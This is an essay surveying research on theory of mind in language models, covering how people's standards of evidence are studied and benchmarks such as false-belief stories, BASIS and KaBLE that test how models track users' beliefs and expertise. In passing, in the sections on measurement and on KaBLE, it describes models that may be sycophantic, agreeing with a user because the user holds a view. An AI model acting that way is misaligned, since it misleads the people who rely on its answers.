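# Theory of mind in language models: how well they model a user's epistemology, and which epistemology they appear to hold

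## What a user's epistemology is, and what it would take to model one

A person's epistemology is the set of standards by which they form, support and revise beliefs, whether or not they could state those standards. Psychologists and education researchers use the word in this sense, while philosophers also use it for the study of knowledge in general. The subject matters for language models because users bring very different standards to a conversation, and the models' own answers display standards too. How well a model represents a user's standards and which standards its own answers follow are separate questions, and the evidence for each comes from different experiments.

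Suppose Ingrid and Marcus both think there is about an 80 per cent chance that zinc lozenges shorten a cold. Ingrid has read summaries of two randomised trials, and Marcus has four friends who say the lozenges work. Then a large and careful trial finds no effect. Ingrid will probably lower her credence (her degree of belief) a good deal, and Marcus may not change his at all. If two of his friends take the lozenges next winter and stay ill for a fortnight anyway, Marcus will change his mind and Ingrid won't. A chatbot with a perfect record of what both of them believe, and how strongly, would have no basis for predicting these reactions, because the record leaves out the standards by which each of them judges evidence.

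The most obvious part of those standards is the kind of evidence a person accepts. *How Do People Know?* (Kuhn, 2001) describes an experiment in which teenagers, community college students and graduate students compared two arguments that advertising makes teenagers smoke. One relied on an explanation, that the advertisements show good-looking people whom teenagers would like to resemble. The other relied on evidence, that smoking went down when cigarette advertisements disappeared from television. The share of students who could say what is good about evidence as such (for instance, that it "really happened") ranged from 11 per cent in the weakest group to 76 per cent in the strongest. Many people seem to accept a claim because it makes sense to them, without separately asking whether it is true.

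Trust in sources is another part of a user's epistemology, and people can disagree about which sources to trust while agreeing on what those sources have said. *Epistemic beliefs' role in promoting misperceptions and conspiracist ideation* (Garrett and Weeks, 2017) cites earlier research showing that many people on the political right in the United States know that climate scientists think humans are warming the planet, but reject that conclusion. More information about the scientists' view would not change their minds, because they already know what it is.

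A person's epistemology also includes how certain they get and how certain they think anyone could be. It includes rules for updating, which cover how far a given piece of evidence should move a credence and when the person reopens a settled question. Finally, each standard applies to a particular range of subjects. Ingrid may want trials for medicines and take a friend's word about restaurants without seeming inconsistent.

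A person's beliefs can change while their epistemology stays the same. In a study by Flaton that Kuhn reports, people awaiting jury service gave and justified a verdict, deliberated with others, and then gave a verdict again. 38 per cent of them switched verdicts, but the quality of the participants' reasoning barely changed, even among those who switched.

### How psychologists study people's epistemologies

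Researchers have divided people's beliefs about knowledge in different ways. According to Richter and Schmid's *Epistemological beliefs and epistemic strategies*, Hofer and Pintrich's 1997 review settled on four dimensions: how certain knowledge is, how simple it is, where it comes from and what justifies it. Garrett and Weeks surveyed nationally representative samples of Americans using short scales for three attitudes: trust in intuition ("I trust my gut to tell me what's true and what's not"), the need for evidence ("Evidence is more important than whether something feels true") and the view that truth is political ("'Facts' depend on their political context"). Respondents who saw truth as political were more likely to accept falsehoods about vaccines, climate and the Iraq war, and trust in intuition was an especially important predictor of belief in conspiracy theories. These are correlations,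 but they suggest that the scales measure something that affects what people believe.

Researchers commonly sort people into three levels by how they understand knowledge. Later studies, including *Post-truth epistemic beliefs rooted in the Dark Factor of Personality*, a 2023 study of vaccine refusal, use the version set out in *The development of epistemological understanding* (Kuhn, Cheney and Weinstock, 2000). An absolutist treats knowledge as fixed fact, so claims are either correct or incorrect, and anyone who looks properly can find out which. A multiplist has noticed that even experts disagree, and concludes that claims are freely chosen opinions, none better than another. An evaluativist accepts that knowledge is uncertain but still compares claims, so two people may both have a reasonable position and one of them may have the better argument and evidence.

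Kuhn argues that only evaluativists have much reason to engage with arguments. Absolutists think anyone can look up the facts, and multiplists think every opinion is as good as every other, so neither group sees much point in justifying a claim. If a chatbot gives a long answer full of studies, an evaluativist has something to weigh, but a multiplist may read it as one more opinion.

Kuhn and colleagues assessed a person's level using fifteen short disagreements between two characters, Robin and Chris, with three each about personal taste, art, values, the social world and the physical world. In one, Robin thinks lying is wrong and Chris thinks it is sometimes permissible. The participant says whether only one of them can be right or whether both could be right to some degree. "Only one" counts as an absolutist answer. Participants who answer "both" are then asked whether one view could be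 more right than the other. "Yes" counts as evaluativist and "no" as multiplist.

The 129 participants ranged from ten-year-olds to doctoral candidates in the philosophy of education. Nearly everyone is a multiplist about taste. Across the other four subjects, only 52 participants stayed at a single level, and 37 of those were multiplists throughout. The rest mixed levels. Ten participants, for example, weighed rival explanations of crime or of the Crimean War as an evaluativist would, yet held that only one account of the atom or the brain could be right. No more than half of any ordinary adult group reached the evaluativist level on any subject. The groups were small (there were five doctoral candidates), so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The mixing is harder to dismiss, and it means that a single label for a user ("this person is a multiplist") will be wrong about much of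 what that user thinks.

Forced-choice questions also don't record people's reasons. A few of the doctoral candidates gave evaluativist answers even about taste, which could be mistaken for snobbery. The researchers had not expected these answers, so they went back and asked why. One candidate explained that people who buy chile peppers have fairly objective ways to measure spiciness, so one of two diners could be more right about a stew.

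These levels appear to predict how people reason outside the questionnaire. Weinstock, whose results Kuhn reports, gave jurors two conflicting histories of a fictitious war and scored their level from how they interpreted the disagreement. The scores predicted seven of eight measures of how the same people reasoned about a trial. Jurors who thought certainty about the war was possible were also the most likely to be highly certain of their verdict. Kuhn concedes that education correlates with both kinds of score and may explain some of the link, though it less easily explains specific matches like the one on certainty.

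Measurement is the weak point of this field. In *Students' Epistemological Beliefs and their Chatbot Preferences in AI-mediated Physics Learning*, Sirnoorkar and Mamidpalliwar (2026) gave a standard 30-item questionnaire to more than a thousand physics students. They checked it with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that comes close to 1 when a person's answers to related questions are consistent. Alpha ranged from 0.64 for beliefs about where the ability to learn comes from to 0.13, which indicates almost no consistency, for beliefs about whether scientific knowledge changes. The questionnaire's designers meant to allow inconsistent answers because, they argue, different contexts trigger different beliefs. They may well be right, but that does not make a student's questionnaire score a better summary of what the student believes.

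Students in the same study said whether they wanted a chatbot that gives direct answers, one that guides them with questions, or a combination. Those who chose the combination scored slightly higher on the questionnaire than those who wanted direct answers, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. A user's preference for how a chatbot behaves is therefore a poor clue to their epistemology.

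Shar, Russ and Laverty (2021), in *Student Epistemological Framing on Paper-Based Assessments*, recorded physics students thinking aloud through exam questions and inferred from their words and behavior what each student thought the task required. One student might think a problem called for finding a formula with the right units, while another might think it called for explaining what happens to a person in a lift. Students mostly kept to one approach, but a feature of the exam question could prompt them to switch. This is good reason to take seriously the idea that a person's standards depend partly on what the situation seems to call for, including in a conversation with a chatbot.

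### Theory of mind and the false-belief task

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what another person believes, knows or wants, and to use it to predict or respond to them. Its best-known test is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner introduced in 1983. A child watches a character put an object in one place and leave. Someone moves the object, and the experimenter asks the child where the character will look for it. To answer correctly, the child has to set aside what they know and name the original place. Children under about four usually fail. Young children also misreport beliefs about how to behave. Kuhn and colleagues recount an experiment in which preschoolers heard about a girl who thinks it is okay to put her feet on the dinner table. Asked a moment later whether the girl thinks this is okay, most three-year-olds said no.

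Children need very little epistemology to pass the false-belief task, because they only have to know whether the character saw the object being moved. *Changing minds* (Magid, Yan and colleagues, 2017) points out that the classic tasks concern access to information and don't test whether children understand that two people can draw different conclusions from identical evidence. Children come to understand this later, at around six or seven.

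Magid and colleagues gave children aged four and a half to six a harder task. The children met a Frog puppet and two boxes, one mostly full of rubber ducks (the Duck box) and one mostly full of ping-pong balls. The Frog left, and the experimenter either swapped the boxes or put them back where they had been. When the Frog returned, the experimenter drew several ducks in a row from the Duck box, sometimes without looking and sometimes by peering in and picking them out. The experimenter then asked the children where the Frog thought the Duck box was now. Several ducks drawn blind are good evidence about which box they came from, but hand-picked ducks are not evidence, since a person can pick ducks out of either box. So a sensible Frog with a false belief should change his mind after blind draws but not after hand-picked ones.

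The children's answers fitted this pattern better than the alternatives, such as a Frog who never learns or a Frow who simply knows what the child knows. This task is much closer to modelling an epistemology than the classic one, because the child has to predict when someone else will change their mind. But the Frog weighs evidence as any reasonable observer would, so a child can predict him by asking what they would conclude in his place. Marcus is harder to predict, because one has to represent standards that one may not share and apply them to evidence that one would weigh differently.

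### Bayes' rule as a yardstick

Claims about how far someone should change their mind need some standard of comparison, and the usual one is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, the rule is:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The left-hand side is the odds on H after the evidence. The right-hand side is the odds before the evidence (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if H is true divided by its probability if H's rival is true. *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90 per cent of sick patients and 30 per cent of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3 to 1. After a positive test the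 odds are 3 to 4, which is a probability of three in seven. A doctor's credence that the patient is sick should therefore rise from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent.

The rule is useful here because its terms cover each part of an epistemology. The prior odds represent how sure Ingrid and Marcus are to begin with, and the likelihood ratio reflects what they count as evidence and whom they trust. Ingrid thinks a trial is much more likely to find no effect if the lozenges do nothing than if they work. Marcus suspects that researchers would have reported the same result either way, so his ratio is 1 to 1 and his credence doesn't change. The ratio for hand-picked ducks is also 1 to 1, for the same reason.

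Ingrid and Marcus both obey Bayes' rule. The rule determines how far a person's credence should move once they have judged how strongly each hypothesis predicts the evidence, but it does not test whether that judgement was sensible. It therefore cannot serve as the correct epistemology, and a person who departs from it is not necessarily a bad reasoner in every respect. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Bayesian decision theory began as a theory of how rational agents should operate, "not how they actually operate". Some people fit the rule badly. For example, a credence of 100 per cent can never fall under Bayes' rule, whatever the evidence, yet people who call themselves certain do change their minds. An experimenter can still use the rule as a benchmark by calculating the credence it implies from a person's own starting credence and their own view of the evidence,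 then measuring how far the person's actual credence is from that number.

### What a test of a language model could measure

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how engineers build one. They first train it to predict the next token in enormous quantities of text, mostly from the internet. That text includes trial reports, testimonials and conspiracy forums, so at this stage the model can continue a passage in Ingrid's manner or in Marcus's. Instruction tuning then trains the model on example requests with suitable responses, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing them. Usually, human raters also mark the model's outputs, and further training makes the kinds of answer they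 prefer more frequent, which builds their idea of a well-supported answer into the model.

The model computes a very large set of intermediate numbers, called activations, as it turns input text into output probabilities. These activations change with context. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat", whose activations may at first carry features of both the animal and the sports equipment, but may lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier in the text. Researchers can record every activation, which nobody can do with a brain, and can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a particular piece of information from them. The activations might also contain information about the user, based on what the user has written. The information that a model infers about a user from the conversation, and that affects its answers, makes up its user model.

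A test that brings together users, models and standards of belief may be measuring any of three things. One is the accuracy of the user model: whether it includes the user's standards as well as the user's beliefs. Give a model Marcus's earlier messages, have it predict his credence after the failed trial, and compare the prediction with what Marcus then reports. Only data from real people can settle whether the prediction was right. (Whether a model keeps apart what Marcus believes and what he knows is a narrower matter of wording.)

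Another is the set of standards the model professes. An experimenter can ask it how much weight a friend's experience deserves against a trial, or give it the disagreements between Robin and Chris. Fluent evaluativist answers would be unsurprising, since there are many textbooks on critical thinking to learn from, and they would be weak evidence about anything beyond the standards it professes.

The remaining target is the set of standards that the model's answers show. The experimenter asks the model the question about lozenges many times without mentioning standards, adding a trial in one version and a friend's story in another, and records which additions change the answer and by how much. This pattern can be measured even if, as *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues, language models have no internal mechanism for holding or revising beliefs.

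These are easy to mistake for one another. Suppose Marcus asks a chatbot whether to keep taking the lozenges, and the reply relies on other people's good experiences with them. The model may have an accurate picture of Marcus and be offering the kind of reason he accepts. It may give too much weight to anecdotes no matter who asks. Or it may be sycophantic, agreeing with Marcus because he holds a view and not because of the reasons for it. A reply that relies on trials is just as ambiguous. The model may have no picture of Marcus, or it may have an accurate one and rely on trials regardless. To tell these cases apart, an experimenter needs at least the model's prediction of what Marcus will conclude, its separate answer to the same question with Marcus left out of the prompt, and Marcus's own response to the evidence.

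## Tests of whether models track what a person knows and believes

Most tests of theory of mind in language models use short stories. The false-belief task is easy to put into text, because the experimenter can describe the moved object and ask the model where the character will look. Chat models answer in words. Base models, which have had no instruction tuning, often can't handle the question format, but an experimenter can still compare the probabilities they give to different endings of the story, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Harder versions nest one belief inside another (Anna thinks that Ben thinks the object has moved) or add characters and have them come and go more often.

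### The early dispute, and where models stand now

Models did well in the first widely discussed tests. Michal Kosinski used forty new false-belief tasks so that models could not have memorised them, written by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. According to *Understanding Large Language Models*, GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) gives GPT-4's score as 75 per cent and mentions a 2024 comparison in which it performed at or above human level on a wider set of tests.

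Tomer Ullman had already shown in 2023 that small changes to the stories could upset such results. In one classic story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the character could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the label had misled them. Ullman suspected that the model was matching the pattern of a familiar story. The disagreement was partly due to differences between the models, since GPT-3.5 was weaker than GPT-4. But the classic stories and their answers are all over the internet, so passing one of these tests is weak evidence of theory of mind in any model.

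Small changes to a story no longer affect the leading models much. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn tested reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Ullman's altered stories might by then have been in the training data, so the researchers wrote new ones on the same principles. The reasoning models, including GPT-5, handled altered stories and reworded prompts better than models that answer at once. De Haan and colleagues think these models have become more reliable at finding the right answer, rather than acquiring a new kind of theory of mind. Model size also matters. In a study of 41 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) by Trott and colleagues, cited in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), larger models were more sensitive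 to what a story implied about a character's knowledge.

Researchers have responded by writing harder stories, and models still do worse than people on some of them. But the extra difficulty may not come from having to reason about minds. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model translate each story into a list of formal actions ("Mary moves to the kitchen"). A computer program then worked out where everyone and everything was after each action, and the model was given this record when it answered the original question. On a test built from long sequences of household actions, this raised GPT-4o's score from 61 to 88 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for people. On a test with several interacting characters, its score rose from 42 to 89 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for people. Much of what had looked like weak reasoning about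 beliefs on these tests was therefore trouble keeping track of a complicated plot. However, when Yi and colleagues examined 40 of the remaining errors, they attributed 27 to reasoning about beliefs and other counterfactuals.

A model may also pass without using anything specific to minds. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (2026) attributes success on one classic task to general mechanisms for detecting divergence. Psychologists have long raised a similar possibility about children by comparing false beliefs with photographs that no longer match the scene. A general mechanism is fine for a chatbot that needs to predict its users, provided the predictions are right. The larger problem is that a user's beliefs, unlike those in the classic task, do not come from one missed event that the prompt describes in full.

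### Reporting a belief and acting on it

A more serious objection is that story tests measure the wrong skill. A tutor may know that a pupil has never met negative numbers and still set an exercise full of them. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026), Saxena, Janzen and Maaß measured two skills separately: explicit theory of mind, which is recognising what someone believes, and applied theory of mind, which is using that belief to predict or evaluate what the person does.

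Three fairly small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-oss-20B, were tested on four existing benchmarks. The clearest is SimpleToM, a set of two-sentence stories about a person who lacks some piece of information. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that the person doesn't know. For example, a story might say that the yoghurt in a sealed pot has gone mouldy, and that Priya picks up the pot and walks to the till. The model then has to answer whether Priya knows about the mould, whether she will pay for the yoghurt or complain about it, and, if she pays, whether that was reasonable.

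Llama answered 99.4 per cent of the first kind of question correctly, 28.9 per cent of the second and 26.2 per cent of the third. Its overall score of 51.5 per cent hides these differences. Each question has only two possible answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. Llama did much worse than that on the second and third kinds because it fairly consistently chose the answer that would be right if Priya knew about the mould. This fits one of the recurring errors that Saxena and colleagues describe, in which predictions follow the facts of the story instead of the information the character has.

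They consider two explanations. Perhaps the models lack some of the reasoning needed to get from a belief to an action. Or perhaps they can do it but usually don't, unless something in the prompt leads them to. To find out, Saxena and colleagues gave the models various kinds of help:

- A reminder to consider the character's mental state raised Llama's score on predicting behaviour from 28.9 to 63.2 per cent.
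- A brief round of extra training on an answered question from a related story, on top of the reminder, took it to 69.7 per cent.
- Answered examples in the prompt, with no extra training, raised it to 66.0 per cent, but Llama's score on judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2 to 14.0 per cent.

The first result favours the second explanation, because a reminder adds no facts to the story. But it can't be the whole explanation. On another benchmark, where characters' mental states change over a series of scenes, the best of three models scored only 42 per cent even when given a table of the correct mental states. The gap also varies by model and benchmark. On SimpleToM it ranged from 21 to 72 percentage points depending on the model, and on a third benchmark it was under nine points. On the benchmark with changing mental states, Qwen did better on the applied questions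 than on the explicit ones.

None of the three models is close to the frontier. Ackerman tested 28 models from seven providers in a text game where the player has to act on what others know. Suppose a teammate sees a ball go into a box and leaves the room. Someone then moves the ball to a bag and puts a banana in the box. The teammate will soon have to say what is in the box, and a correct answer earns the team a point. The player can pass, or give up half a point to tell the teammate. Telling is the right move here, but it would waste half a point if the teammate had seen the swap. When the models had to act without writing out their reasoning first, those older than GPT-5 did no better than chance, while the most recent ones matched the human participants, a non-random sample of ten people recruited from AI-alignment Slack channels.

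Ackerman also lengthened the scenarios. Adding irrelevant events made little consistent difference to models that answered at once, but adding changes in what the characters believed lowered their accuracy. This suggests that the models were tracking beliefs, since the result is hard to explain if they were only reacting to the general look of the story. The same models still failed when the player had out-of-date information and should have asked the teammate, unless they reasoned in writing first.

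The evidence on frontier models is mixed, and results depend a good deal on how researchers choose the tasks. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) placed models in a simulated house where each had private information and could send only a few messages. On the hard set of tasks, none of seven frontier models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they answered 45 per cent of direct questions about each other's knowledge correctly. These figures are not directly comparable, because the models had to succeed three times running at acting and only once at answering. On single attempts, Gemini Pro still completed only 6.7 per cent of the hard tasks, while answering 63.3 per cent of the questions correctly. But the researchers had generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that earlier models had failed. On the standard set, Gemini Flash completed 42.5 per cent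 of the tasks and answered only 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could cause characters to hold particular beliefs. The model received a goal, such as making one character believe that another is in the lobby, and had to achieve it by moving people and objects between rooms. GPT-5 succeeded about 80 per cent of the time, more often than the human participants. On goals that involved false beliefs, it did about as well at acting as at answering questions about the finished story. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse at acting than at answering. Some models, but not all, are therefore much worse at using beliefs than at reporting them, and a good score on belief questions doesn't rule out this gap.

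### Coordinating with a partner who knows less

In all of these tests, the model gets a description of events and has to work out who saw what. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, July 2026) describes no events and instead tells each model what its partner knows. Its game uses Schelling points, which are options that people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to find them the obvious choice.

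Two copies of the same model play a game together. In one round, one copy acts as a tailor and the other as a surgeon, and both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". They win if they choose the same word. The word they should choose depends on what each copy knows.

If the surgeon and the tailor know each other's professions, "stitches" is the natural choice because it relates to both. If the tailor knows about the surgeon but the surgeon knows nothing about the partner, the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric or to see stitches as something they share. The tailor should therefore choose "scalpel". The surgeon, who knows that the partner knows the surgeon's profession, should expect this and choose "scalpel" too. If neither knows anything about the other, both should ignore their professions and choose "bicycle".

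Rocca and colleagues ran ten such scenarios with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. When one player knew more than the other, most of the other models made the expected choice in only 20 to 30 per cent of games. They usually failed because the better-informed player did not account for what its partner didn't know. When neither player knew anything, most models almost always failed, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless it was prompted to consider what the other player knew.

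The expected answer in this last condition is debatable. A tailor who sees "scalpel" on the list might guess that the partner is a surgeon and sensibly choose "stitches". But this explains few of the failures, because in the great majority at least one player chose the word for their own profession. A bigger limitation is that nobody has yet tried the game on people, so it is hard to judge how bad these scores are. The models tested were also weak, apart from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most were open-weight models with 31 billion parameters or fewer.

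The models treated information they had as if their partner had it too. People make the same mistake, for example when an expert uses an abbreviation that nobody else in the room has heard of. A chatbot that does this will misjudge its users even if the conversation contains all the relevant facts about them.

### Users who are wrong about their own problem

Users make requests without listing what they know, and a request may rest on a mistake. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from such cases. It first appeared in February 2026, and the current version has 390 items on software, education, culture and personal preferences.

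In one item, a Western home cook asks for help dissolving Chinese sesame paste in boiling water to make soup stock. The cook has used miso and stock cubes and assumes the paste works the same way, but it is a dipping sauce and too oily to dissolve in water. The cook tries more heat and more stirring, then adds soy sauce because the broth looks watery. Next, the cook mixes a little paste in a side bowl, gets a smooth, creamy sauce, and concludes that the method works after all. The cook then ruins dinner by trying the same thing in the big pot.

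Ruan and colleagues compare two answers to this item, both from models outside their main comparison. InternLM accepted the plan and suggested egg yolk or starch to force the paste and water together. GPT-5 told the cook that the paste is a dipping sauce, not a stock. It also explained well how the cook had gone wrong, including that the cook had taken the success in the bowl as proof.

The main comparison covers six models and gives each answer three scores. "Belief" measures how well the model identifies the user's mistaken belief, "Profile" how well it describes the background that led to that belief, such as experience with stock cubes, and "Solution" how well it solves the actual problem. The researchers either asked for the three things separately or told the model to work out the belief and profile first and then use them in its solution. They also varied how much of the earlier conversation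 the model could see. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol as percentages of checklist points, averaged over the four subjects.

| What GPT-5.6 Sol had to work with | Belief | Profile | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone, three separate questions | 46 | 24 | 24 |
| The request alone, told to consider the user first | 55 | 24 | 37 |
| The same instruction, with five turns of conversation | 66 | 37 | 60 |
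| The same instruction, with ten turns of conversation | 69 | 42 | 68 |

The most interesting result is the rise from 24 to 37 in the last column, because the task did not change. An ordinary instruction to think step by step raised the score only to 26, so the improvement came from thinking about the user rather than from thinking in general. Ruan and colleagues also gave models the belief and profile of a different user, which made the models' solutions worse on average. As Saxena and colleagues also found with their reminders, models can make more use of a person's beliefs than they do by default.

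The improvement with longer conversations is harder to interpret, because ten turns give the model more information about the problem as well as about the user. For example, the detail that the sesame paste won't dissolve after repeated stirring is also information about how sesame paste behaves.

There are other reasons for caution. The users are fictional, and a language model wrote their beliefs, requests and conversations. Another model, Qwen3.8-27B, marked the answers and is also one of the six being compared, though its marks agreed with those of human experts in 83 to 87 per cent of a sample.

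In a smaller study in the same paper, software experts read 100 long conversations between real programmers and coding agents, and judged that the programmer's initial instruction was incomplete or incorrect in 47 of them. They attributed 42 of these problems to something about the programmer, usually a limited view of the project. The agent noticed and dealt with the problem in only nine of the 47 cases. In 22 it followed the instruction, and in 16 it asked questions but worked within the programmer's mistaken understanding. This poor result is better evidence than the sesame paste example, because nobody wrote these programmers' mistakes for a test.

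### How much the user already knows

To decide how much to explain, a chatbot also needs some idea of the user's expertise on the question. In *Clarify User Expertise* (August 2026), Cao and Huang tested whether models can judge this from the question alone. They gave GPT-4o exam questions as though users had asked them, and had it place the user at one of five levels, from novice to expert, or answer "unknown". They repeated each question five times and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when the answers agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

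With a plain prompt, kappa was 0.41 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many academic fields, and 0.31 on a set of school science questions, so GPT-4o could rate the same user as a beginner on one run and an expert on the next. Some other methods looked more stable, but for reasons unrelated to how well they assessed the user. One took a majority vote over several answers, which reduces disagreement even when the answers are wrong. Another reached 0.72 on the school questions mainly because it answered "unknown" 94 per cent of the time.

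Cao and Huang count frequent abstention as a failing. It seems to me more natural to count it as good sense.

An examiner wrote these questions, so their wording contains no information about the imagined user, and "unknown" is the right answer. GPT-4o correctly abstained 83 per cent of the time on the school questions but only 28 per cent of the time on MMLU-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a much newer model, never abstained on either set.

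Cao and Huang suggest that models guess more readily on the harder questions because technical vocabulary makes people look like experts. Anyone can paste a question full of jargon into a chatbot, and a computer science student can ask about quantum computing without understanding much of the physics. The difference between the two sets of questions fits this explanation, but Cao and Huang did not test it by varying only the jargon. *ExPerT* (2026) addresses the same concern in the instructions for its expertise classifier, which call for "strict safeguards against overestimating expertise" and include a warning that a novice may have copied the technical terms.

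The obvious remedy is to ask the user, and Cao and Huang built a system that does so, with an average of 1.2 questions before it answers. In tests with human participants and GPT-4o, it identified the participant's level correctly 69 per cent of the time on MMLU-Pro and 77 per cent on the school questions. An existing method that asks no questions scored 20 per cent, the same as guessing at random among the five levels. The participants were playing assigned roles, with a list of the concepts that someone at their level should know, and real users' knowledge probably fits the levels less neatly.

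A model's mistakes about a user's expertise affect what the user learns from it. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared the advice on quitting smoking that six models gave to twelve invented users. Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer facts than self-described novices who asked the same question. The invented experts also differed from the novices in occupation and smoking history, so expertise may not be the only cause. Still, a nurse who mentions being a nurse to get a more detailed answer may receive less information.

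### What the scores leave out

Nearly all of these tests score whether a model can tell what a person knows or believes, and hardly any score whether it can tell what the person would count as a reason to think otherwise. A person's standards of evidence are distinct from their expertise and from any false beliefs those standards led to. A pharmacist who knows a great deal about zinc may still give more weight to what customers say than to a trial, while a novice may refuse to believe anything without a trial.

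Two studies come close to testing whether a model tracks a user's epistemology. Cao and Huang's system records whether the user relies on general rules or accumulated experience, and whether they decide step by step or by intuition. Those are partly facts about the user's epistemology. But the system then reduces these notes to one of five levels of expertise, and the experiment checks only the level.

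The sesame paste example comes even closer, because the cook trusts a small success in a bowl over repeated failures in a pot, and GPT-5's answer reflected this. The benchmark does not test whether a model can predict what would persuade the cook to stop, such as an explanation of why oil and water separate, the word of a friend who makes hot pot every week, or another ruined pot. Because the cook is invented, there would be no way to check the prediction. A model could get full marks on all of these tests and still expect Ingrid and Marcus to react to the failed zinc trial in the same way.

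## Tests of whether models separate belief, knowledge and fact

In a belief confirmation task, a user states a belief and the model has to say whether the user holds it. The model doesn't have to infer the belief, only to keep the question of whether the user holds it separate from whether it is true. Many models have done badly at this task, although it seems simple.

### The KaBLE benchmark

The main test is KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Language Evaluation). Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues published its results in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) describes how they built it. They started with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, including history, mathematics and medicine. Half were true statements, which they checked against sources such as Britannica and NASA, and half were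 false versions of those statements with a key detail changed. From these they made 13,000 questions in 13 tasks and put them to 24 models. Some tasks are about whether a claim is true, some about whether a person believes it, and some about what follows if one person knows that another knows it.

*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the benchmark, uses the popular idea that cracking your knuckles gives you arthritis. The user says they believe this and then asks, "Do I believe that cracking my knuckles will give me arthritis?" The model can answer yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is yes, regardless of the medical evidence, because the user has just said so.

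GPT-4o answered correctly for 98.2 per cent of true beliefs but only 64.4 per cent of false ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. Yet when asked only whether a statement was true, the newer models (GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models) averaged about 91 per cent and did equally well on true and false statements, according to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

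Models were much better at recognising false beliefs when the believer was someone other than the user. The newer models recognised false beliefs held by a third person, such as James or Mary, 95 per cent of the time, compared with 62.6 per cent for false beliefs held by the user. Nature Asia also reports that, for third-person beliefs, accuracy was 15.5 per cent lower for false beliefs than for true ones in the older models, but only 1.6 per cent lower in the newer ones. For the user's own beliefs, the difference was 38.6 per cent in the older models and still 34.3 per cent in the newer ones.

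Zou told Dolan that the results suggest models "do not have a good mental model of the users", which is more than the results show. A model that can say that Mary wrongly believes something can separate a belief from the facts, so its trouble with the user must have another cause. The researchers suspect training that prioritizes factual accuracy and helpfulness. This would explain why models handle Mary's beliefs better than the user's, since a chatbot's training presumably includes many cases where it should correct the user and few where it should correct a third party such as Mary.

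### Acknowledging a belief and correcting it

In KaBLE's confirmation task, models often corrected a user's false belief when they should have acknowledged that the user held it. Some press accounts report the opposite, including Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, which says all the models "systematically failed to correct the false belief". The task gives credit only for acknowledging the belief, so a model that corrected every false belief and acknowledged none would score zero on those items. A high score doesn't guarantee that a model responds well to people who are wrong, because a sycophantic model could get full marks.

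There are still good reasons to want a model to acknowledge a user's false belief. In Stanford University's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief*, Zou imagines telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asking what percentage he believes they use. The chatbot, he says, asks for more context and explains that the idea is a myth. A tutor who did this would have trouble helping a pupil who thinks an eighth is bigger than a quarter, because the tutor needs to know what the pupil thinks to explain the mistake.

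In Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*, Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a lecturer at Toulouse Business School who was not involved in the study, sensibly suggests that models first recognise the belief and then correct it if appropriate. In an ordinary conversation, a chatbot can do both in one sentence ("You do, but it's a myth"). KaBLE's three options only allow it to recognise the belief, so the scores may make the models look less helpful than they would be in practice.

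Another finding is that accuracy fell sharply when the question became "Do I really believe" the claim. On false beliefs, Llama 3.3 70B went from 94.2 to 63.6 per cent. Dolan reports this as a possible sign of superficial pattern matching, but it is weaker evidence of a flaw than it looks. People who ask whether they really believe something are usually wondering whether they are sincere, or whether they would act on it. One earlier statement doesn't settle that, so "undeterminable" is a fair answer.

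### Confusion about the task

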